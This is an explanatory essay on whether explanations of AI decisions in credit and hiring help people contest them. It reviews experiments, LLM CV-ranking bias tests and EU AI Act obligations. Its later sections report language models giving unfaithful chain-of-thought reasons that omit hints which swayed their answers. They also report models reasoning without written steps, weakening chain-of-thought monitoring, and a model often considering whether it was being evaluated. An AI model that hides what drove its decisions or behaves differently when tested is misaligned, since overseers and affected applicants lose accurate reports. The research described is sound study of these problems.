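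The most promising remedy is to tell people afterwards whether the AI was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. When participants got explanations and learned the correct answers, people working with AI tended to do better than either the person or the AI alone (g = 0.30). When they got explanations without the answers, they clearly did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). Without explanations, learning the answers made no clear difference.

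The positive estimate rests on 24 results, and its margin of error includes zero. None of the papers randomly varied whether participants learned the answers, so other differences between studies could explain the gap. It is still plausible that learning the answers makes explanations easier to use, because it shows people which kinds of explanation accompany mistakes.

This kind of learning is hard in lending, because a borrower may take years to default and a bank never finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study also complained that they got no feedback on their own or the AI's performance. A bank could instead train loan officers on old loans whose outcomes it knows, including some that the model got wrong.

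Dividing the work is another option. The 2026 meta-analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a separate analysis of 52 health care studies, which found that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. In the loan example, the model could estimate the chance of repayment while the officer checks the facts behind the missed payments, which the model can't do.

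### Whether applicants can spot a wrong refusal

The best evidence on affected people comes from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine they had applied for credit (*Credit where credit is due*, 2025). Each participant saw five applicants' profiles and a simple algorithm's decision on each, and accepted or challenged each decision. They earned money for correct answers.

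Two of the five decisions were correct, and the other three were wrongful refusals. In the first wrongful refusal, the algorithm had used a debt collection record that didn't belong to the applicant. In the second, it had relied on one unfavourable fact and left out an income of £180,000. In the third, it had left out relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four explanations. The first and simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, where each item came from and how the applicant compared with past applicants. The second listed only the factors the algorithm considered and the importance and direction of each, much like reason codes based on SHAP values. The third combined elements of the first two, and the fourth added the exact rule. The last three columns of the table give the change in percentage points from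 the first explanation.

| Result | Data only | Main factors | Combined | Combined, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged decisions correctly, all five cases | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Challenged the refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged the refusal based on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
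| Identified the most important factor | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
| Found the information sufficient | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about challenging a decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People who learned more about the algorithm's logic better understood which factor mattered most. They also felt more confident but were worse at recognising wrongful refusals. Only 31% of those who saw the exact rule challenged the refusal of an applicant with an income of £280,000.

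Belton and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that people who saw the logic checked whether the algorithm had followed it and stopped asking whether the logic made sense. General suspicion can't explain the first group's better performance, because more than 90% of participants in every group accepted the correct decisions.

Every group in the trial received an explanation, so the trial compares kinds of explanation and can't show that a refused applicant would do better with none. Each type of error appeared in only one case, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the error from the details of that applicant. The applicants were also imaginary, whereas a real person may know at once that a debt isn't theirs and has more reason to object.

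Nearly everyone noticed when the data was wrong, and a list of the main factors helped slightly, which is reassuring for a bank. The results for flawed logic are more worrying, because the detailed letter that would probably satisfy a European court resembles the explanations that made people less likely to challenge flawed logic.

### Deciding whether to appeal

People expect explanations to help them appeal. In US workshops described in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), one participant said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." Another pointed out that an explanation might show there was no reason to appeal.

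The British trial suggests that applicants will manage this better for factual errors than for bad rules. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. An applicant's strongest argument would be that they would have repaid, and a somewhat weaker one is that the facts the bank had did not justify a refusal. The paper argues that explanations, even combined with common sense, support neither argument. They can show only that the model is inaccurate for this applicant or makes a mistake on some similar case. Evidence that equally accurate models disagree about the applicant, for example, would help more, but an applicant can't produce it without the bank's cooperation.

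If a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved their loan had their debt been lower, this counterfactual explanation shows them how to get a different answer next time, but not whether the refusal was justified. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) makes the same distinction between improving a future decision and overturning a past one. It adds that when a person makes the final decision, the applicant also needs to know how that person used the model's recommendation, which no explanation of the model can tell them.

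### Improving the next application

US lawmakers expected reasons for refusal to have a "pervasive and valuable educational benefit", according to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019). *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) likewise says the reasons are meant to show consumers where they fell short so that they can improve their application or correct errors.

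Applicants first have to understand the explanation, and studies differ on which kind is clearest. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found that participants in a loan decision study reported understanding counterfactuals less well than explanations based on the main factors. The medical imaging review describes an experiment with 118 non-experts in which counterfactual images scored higher than two attribution methods on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The results may differ because an altered picture is easier to understand than an altered loan application. Both studies relied at least partly on participants' ratings of their own understanding, and the British trial gives some reason to distrust such ratings.

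Even a reader who understands a true reason may not benefit from it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing in the United States. The family has too many assets and owns a suitable home, and either fact is enough for a refusal. The explanation mentions only the assets. The family brings them below the limit and reapplies, but is refused again, this time because of the home.

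Arunkumar V examined seven sets of rules for computer access and public benefits. In six of them, when several independent reasons led to a refusal, fixing any single one almost never helped. The calculation covers possible combinations of facts, not real applicants, so it doesn't show how many families this affects. It does show that confirming a stated reason is true isn't enough to tell whether acting on it would help.

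Credit scores can produce the same problem. In the earlier loan example, a longer credit history alone would not have been enough for approval, so a letter that named only the short history could lead the applicant to wait years and still be refused. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) reports that in one test, 22.2% of refused people could not have gained approval by changing anything in their power, so any list of reasons would have misled them if they took it as advice.

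None of these studies followed real applicants to a second application, so they leave open whether fifty years of refusal letters have helped Americans get credit.

### Fairness without understanding

Explanations can make people feel more fairly treated. In *Rejected by an AI?*, Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2025) showed 921 people descriptions of a job application rejected by either an AI or a human recruiter, with or without an explanation. Whoever had made the decision, people who read an explanation rated the outcome, the process and their treatment as fairer, and were more willing to recommend the employer.

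All of these outcomes are perceptions. The study didn't ask whether participants could tell a justified rejection from a mistaken one.

In *Explaining Algorithms*, Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026) surveyed representative samples of adults in France, Germany and Italy about six AI and algorithmic systems in fields such as finance, health and employment. Adding a non-technical explanation made people modestly more willing to let a system decide. It did so mostly by improving their attitude towards the system, and less by changing what they believed about it.

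The University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* describes an experiment in which an online exercise accepted or rejected nearly 250 people for a job. Claims that the AI was unbiased did not convince them and may have caused resentment. This doesn't contradict Malin and colleagues, because claiming that a system is fair is different from giving a reason. An older study, *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), compared four styles of explanation in experiments with 325 and 65 people. According to Belton and colleagues' summary, the style mattered less to people's sense of justice than the situation did.

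Feeling fairly treated matters to a person who has lost a job or a loan, but it is an unreliable measure of legal success because it doesn't show whether people can contest a decision. A bank could rewrite its letters, receive fewer complaints and conclude that its explanations had improved, when the new letters had only made wrongful refusals easier to accept.

### How far the objections to these experiments hold

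Defenders of explanation duties can fairly object that most experiments are too short. Berger and colleagues found that participants in the typical study in the 2024 meta-analysis judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice or being shown the correct answers. A loan officer works with the same model for years, but that experience helps only if the officer finds out which decisions were wrong, and most lending jobs don't provide that feedback. The objection is strongest where people quickly learn whether a decision was right, such as when they check a flagged card payment with the customer.

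A related objection is that many participants are untrained. The 2026 meta-analysis gives this some support, since people recruited through online task platforms gained less from AI than others did. But the objection doesn't explain the results from clinicians, neurosurgeons, recruiters and bankers, who knew their fields well. They mostly lacked training in the particular system and its typical mistakes. The AI Act already requires overseers to be competent and trained, so these experiments are stronger evidence against giving staff only general training than against the requirement itself.

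The complaint that researchers tested poor explanations is harder to assess. Highlighting areas of a medical image shows a doctor which areas influenced a model's output but not how, and better explanations might have helped more in the *JAMA* trial. The complaint applies less to the British trial, which used plain language and tables to explain a decision tree whose rule the researchers could state exactly. Participants who saw that rule did worst. Experts may still be able to find errors in a readable model, but ordinary applicants may not.

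Laboratory tasks also lack the stakes of a real decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective US college, explains that better evidence is rare because researchers usually can't randomly give some real applicants worse predictions, which would harm them. Explanations are easier to test than predictions, since a bank can vary the wording of a letter without changing the decision. British financial firms must already test their communications with customers where appropriate. A bank could randomly assign refused applicants to receive one of two accurate versions of its letter, then compare how many find errors in their data, how many appeals succeed and how many applicants get a loan the next time.

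## Whether language models can explain their own decisions

Many organisations now use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for decisions that used to need a specialised model. An employer can send CVs to a language model through a paid interface and ask it to rank the applicants. A hospital can do the same with notes on waiting patients, and an insurer with claims. The supplier runs the model on its own computers, so the deployer sends text and gets text back but can't inspect the computation in between.

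### Why deployers turn to the model's own reasons

SHAP suits a credit model, which takes a fixed list of facts as input. A language model comparing two 600-word CVs processes 1,200 words, few of which mean much alone. An attribution method such as SHAP has to remove words and measure what changes, but removing "not" from "has not managed staff" reverses a fact. The result is also hard to use, because an applicant learns little from a list in which "warehouse" contributed 0.03 and "led" contributed 0.02.

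The employer could instead remove whole sections, such as education or work history. Eight sections make only 256 combinations, few enough to run through a paid interface. But the explanation might then be that work history counted most, which doesn't tell applicants what was wrong with theirs.

A language model gives reasons for its decisions in plain language as soon as someone asks. The reasons are specific and polite, cost almost nothing to generate, and look like the non-technical explanations that guides to Article 86 recommend. An employer that has rejected 500 applicants will be tempted to paste these reasons into its letters.

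A language model generates its explanation in the same way as any other text, and the explanation can be plausible without being faithful to what drove the decision. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit a factor that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite a factor that didn't. In one of its examples, a model judged who was more qualified to be a nurse, an intelligent and compassionate 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman who enjoys helping people and is good at solving problems. The model gave the woman 74% and the man 26%. An explanation that mentioned only her problem-solving would be incomplete if her age or sex had also influenced the answer.

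### A test with two CVs

A deployer can check for both faults without examining the model's internals, by changing the CVs and prompting it again. Suppose a warehouse company uses a language model to choose between two applicants for a supervisor's job. Thomas Becker (CV A) has led a team of twelve. Yusuf Demir (CV B) has led a team of eight but has two more years of experience. The model ranks Becker first, and its stated reason is that he has led a larger team.

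Language models can give different answers to the same request, so the company runs each version 100 times. It shows CV A first in half of the runs, in case the order affects the answer. The results in the table are invented.

| Version | Runs in which CV A wins |
|---|---|
| Original CVs | 80 of 100 |
| Becker's team reduced to eight, nothing else changed | 78 of 100 |
| Names swapped, nothing else changed | 55 of 100 |

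The explanation cited team size, which made almost no difference to the decision, and left out the names, which made a large difference. It was therefore both unsound and incomplete, but a recruiter comparing it with the two CVs would have found nothing wrong. When the model chooses CV B, it can cite that candidate's two extra years of experience, which sounds just as reasonable.

The company can't rule out a small effect of team size, because with 100 runs of each version, chance alone could produce a difference of 11 or 12 points. Reliably detecting a drop from 80% to 78% would take about 6,500 runs of each version. A factor can also influence the ranking without showing up in this test if another fact would have been enough to decide the ranking without it.

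Names are an imperfect test of ethnicity because they can also suggest age or social class. Using many names reduces this problem. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), which tests CV screening by changing only the applicant's full name, uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender.

### How much identity affects the results

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison using 2,484 anonymous CVs. They created twelve versions of each CV, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and kept the work history, education and skills the same. Five language models estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert.

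All five models gave the male versions an average salary between 0.98% and 2.82% higher in both roles. Part of the gap came from wording, because the researchers had described men with adjectives such as "decisive" and women with adjectives such as "empathetic". In a smaller test on 300 CVs, they gave both versions the same descriptions. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models for the ordinary recruiter's role, but in only one of four for the senior role.

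The models also wrote short rationales, which used warmer and less assertive adjectives for women. These differences mostly reflected adjectives already in the CVs, and the name, title and pronouns rarely had a significant effect of their own on the wording. An employer that checked the tone of the rationales for bias could therefore have missed an effect visible in the salaries.

The study included older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, so newer ones may behave differently. Karvonen and Marks (2025), whose work Keita and colleagues cite, found bias in the opposite direction, with differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. These differences appeared when the researchers added realistic context to the prompts, and simple instructions to avoid bias didn't prevent them. An employer therefore can't assume it knows which group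 its model favours.

### Planting a hint and looking for it in the reasons

Researchers usually can't tell what drove a model's answer, so some add a possible influence themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably influenced its answer, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

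In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested language models that wrote out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Some prompts suggested an answer, and others included worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). These cues changed many answers, but of 426 explanations that supported the cued answer, only one mentioned the cue.

By 2025, developers were training "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought. Chen and colleagues tested two of them with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so a deployer shouldn't take detail as a sign that an explanation is faithful.

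Young then ran the test on twelve models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 of them. The worst model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in 39.7% of its influenced runs, and the best did so in 89.9%. The hint acknowledged least often (35.5%) was a statement that the model had already given a particular answer.

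The most important result for deployers is that a keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. An employer would normally take its reasons from the final answer. Young thinks models recognise the hint's influence but suppress any mention of it in their answers. Another possible cause is that answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning. The percentages also depend on how researchers count, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

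Exam questions are very different from CVs or medical notes. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) uses the method to test commercial models on medical reasoning, which is closer to triage. It adds a hint that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, then counts how often the model follows it and how often the explanation mentions it. A hospital could adapt this by adding a referring doctor's mistaken guess to a patient's notes, then checking whether the patient's priority changes and whether the stated reasons mention the guess.

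Written reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues describe it as effective for detecting misbehaviour in current models, and found that longer reasoning generally gives a monitor more useful information. But a monitor only needs a sign of misbehaviour, whereas a rejected applicant needs the main reasons for the decision.

### Reasoning that models don't write down

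Hint tests measure what a model leaves out of its written reasoning. A newer concern is that models can now solve harder problems without writing any reasoning.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what appeared in their chains of thought when told to. The company considered this good news because it suggested that models might also be unable to hide their reasoning from a monitor.

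OpenAI's next study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, November 2026), was less reassuring. It examined how different stages of development affect a model's ability to solve problems without written reasoning and its ability to control what its written reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at unwritten reasoning, and some changes to a model's architecture also improved it. Later training by trial and error, or on text from other models, could increase control over written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call these abilities imperfect measures of how easily a model can be monitored, but they expect monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects further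 evidence linking text prediction to unwritten reasoning and asks all leading developers to publish their figures.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found similar changes when it tested models before their release. Its technical report of 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

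AISI measured unwritten reasoning by giving models maths problems without letting them write out any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model. When AISI told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning, recent models did this better than older ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The report has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

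*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an independent analysis based on 37 sets of tasks, reached a similar estimate of 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about three minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5. The estimate is rough. Astra solved ten of the sets almost perfectly, so the analysts added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumed the model would fail them all. Without this assumption, their main estimate rises from about 19 minutes to two and a half hours.

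A recruiter might compare two CVs in a few minutes. The tests suggest that a current model could choose between the candidates, Becker and Demir, before it writes any reasons. However, the tests used maths, puzzles and similar tasks, so their results may not carry over to hiring. If they do, the model's reasons could justify a choice it had already made, and nothing would ensure that they were true.

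In 96% of runs in one AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it. The warehouse company should therefore make its altered CVs look like ordinary applications and send them through its normal system. Otherwise, the model may treat them differently from real applications.

### What the deployer can see

Many deployers never see the full chain of thought. *Beyond Training* (2026) checked suppliers' documentation in May and found that OpenAI's interface provided summaries of the reasoning but not the original text. Anthropic's default varied by model, and for some, including Mythos, it left the reasoning out. A summary is less useful as evidence because it may omit the one sentence that mentioned the applicant's name.

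Suppliers know more about how readable their models' reasoning is, but they don't have to tell an employer. Constantin (2026) explains in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that suppliers report this to the AI Office under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

### Looking inside the model

Another approach is to study the model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a CV, instead of what it writes. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to concepts such as gender, then alter them to see how the model's output changes.

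This work already has practical uses. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that correct particular faults without retraining the whole model, and notes that Anthropic analysed activations during a safety audit of Claude. Karvonen and Marks found patterns related to race and gender in several open models and neutralised them, which reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points. Neutralising such patterns could help Demir more than an explanation would, because it reduces the influence of his name on the ranking.

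Most of these methods need the model's weights and activations, and a paid interface normally provides neither. The warehouse company would have to run an open model itself, which may be less capable than the best commercial ones, or persuade its supplier to do the analysis. Orgad and colleagues add that users need a deep understanding of how models work and experience with specialised software, which people outside the research field often lack.

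Even with full access to the model, the company couldn't yet give Demir a proper explanation by studying its internal signals. Orgad and colleagues describe translating these signals into meaningful concepts as a critical bottleneck. A typical finding might be that two layers of the model interact, but a developer or doctor needs to know which facts mattered. In addition, many studies of how models work look only at how a model chooses its next word, while a ranking with reasons can run to hundreds of words.

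A model can also detect something without using it. Activations showing that the model detected Demir's probable ethnicity don't prove that ethnicity affected his ranking. To test that, the company would have to suppress that pattern in the activations and run the comparison again. A changed result would show that ethnicity had affected the ranking, but swapping the names gives similar evidence with far less work. Neither test would tell Demir what else had counted against him.

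For now, a deployer with access to the weights can use these methods to look for bias across many applicants and reduce it. It should still compare them with simpler remedies, since Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark in which changing the prompt or retraining the model often steered its behaviour better.

### What model suppliers must pass on

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which other companies can build into many products. In hiring, one company often supplies the model, another is the provider of the recruitment system, and a third is the employer. But an employer that builds its own ranking tool is also its provider.

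*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines what the provider of a recruitment system needs to know. It draws on work with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a recruitment system that uses another company's language model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist.

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the model's supplier to prepare two sets of documents. The more detailed set, listed in Annex XI, covers the model's design, its training and the reasons for the main design choices. Only the AI Office and national authorities can request it. Companies that build on the model get the Annex XII documents, which contain only high-level information about the model, its development and its data, and the supplier can still protect its trade secrets. Suppliers of open-source models are exempt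 from preparing either set unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, but their customers can examine the model themselves.

Punzi and colleagues argue that neither of the Act's other mechanisms closes this gap. The code of practice includes a standard form for a model's intended purpose, known limitations and integration requirements, but it is voluntary and largely keeps the same division between authorities and customers. Article 25(4) requires component suppliers and the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the suppliers will give. The AI Office can recommend model terms for these agreements but hasn't published any, so a small company has to negotiate with a much larger one on its own.

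The paper turns Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 requirements and 488 questions to help providers collect the evidence they need. One question is what information and tools help recruiters interpret a score. Even with a closed model, the provider can test the system from outside, for example by removing facts from a CV and recording how the score changes. If the model is open, the provider can also apply attribution methods to the model's internal representation of the CV.

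The paper concludes that the provider of a recruitment system built on a closed model remains responsible for compliance but depends on information that the Act only partly guarantees. This makes the system harder for the employer to oversee, which in turn affects applicants. The paper doesn't conclude that such systems are unlawful. Its argument is convincing as an analysis of the documents, but the researchers developed their questions with one bank and haven't yet tested them with users in a working recruitment system.

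More documentation would help with bias testing and oversight, but it wouldn't explain why Demir came second. Even the detailed set of documents describes the model as a whole, so an employer would learn how the supplier trained it but not what it did with two particular CVs. Continued access to the version of the model that ranked Demir would be more useful for explaining the ranking.

### Explaining the procedure instead

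One objection is that the law doesn't require anyone to explain a language model. Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Employers have never had to explain what happens in a recruiter's brain, and Europe's top court has accepted that companies need not disclose their full algorithm. On this view, the warehouse company can tell Demir which criteria it gave the model, how it used the ranking, who reviewed it and why that person chose Becker.

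The argument is strong if a recruiter reads both CVs and decides independently. The recruiter's reasons are then main elements of the decision, and the company can describe the ranking as one piece of advice. The argument is much weaker if 500 people apply and the recruiter opens only the top 20 CVs, because the model has then in effect rejected the other 480. The criteria in the prompt show only what the company asked the model to do. The company could truthfully say that it told the model to compare experience and leadership, and Demir still wouldn't learn that his name had counted against him. The top court requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" in automated decisions, which a list of instructions doesn't provide.

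The company could instead change the procedure to make it easier to explain. The recruitment system that Punzi and colleagues describe reads CVs in one step and scores them in another. A language model could extract facts such as years of experience, team size and certificates from a CV without a name on it, and a points-based scorecard could then rank the candidates. The company could tell Demir how many points he received for each fact. The model might still misread a CV, but Demir could spot this, as most people did in the British credit experiment when a refusal was based on wrong data.

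For many insurance claims, a model could find the date and type of damage, and a fixed rule could then check them against the policy. This method is harder to apply to triage, because a patient's urgency may depend on details missing from any list prepared in advance. A scorecard for job applicants could also miss important details and undervalue someone with an unusual career.

A deployer that still wants the language model to rank applicants could give them only reasons that the deployer has tested. For example, the company could add a forklift licence to Demir's CV, run the comparison another 100 times, and tell him about the licence only if it clearly changed the result. This counterfactual explanation needs no access to the model's weights. The company would have to repeat the test for each applicant who asked, and the answer would hold only for that version of the model and that pair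 of CVs.
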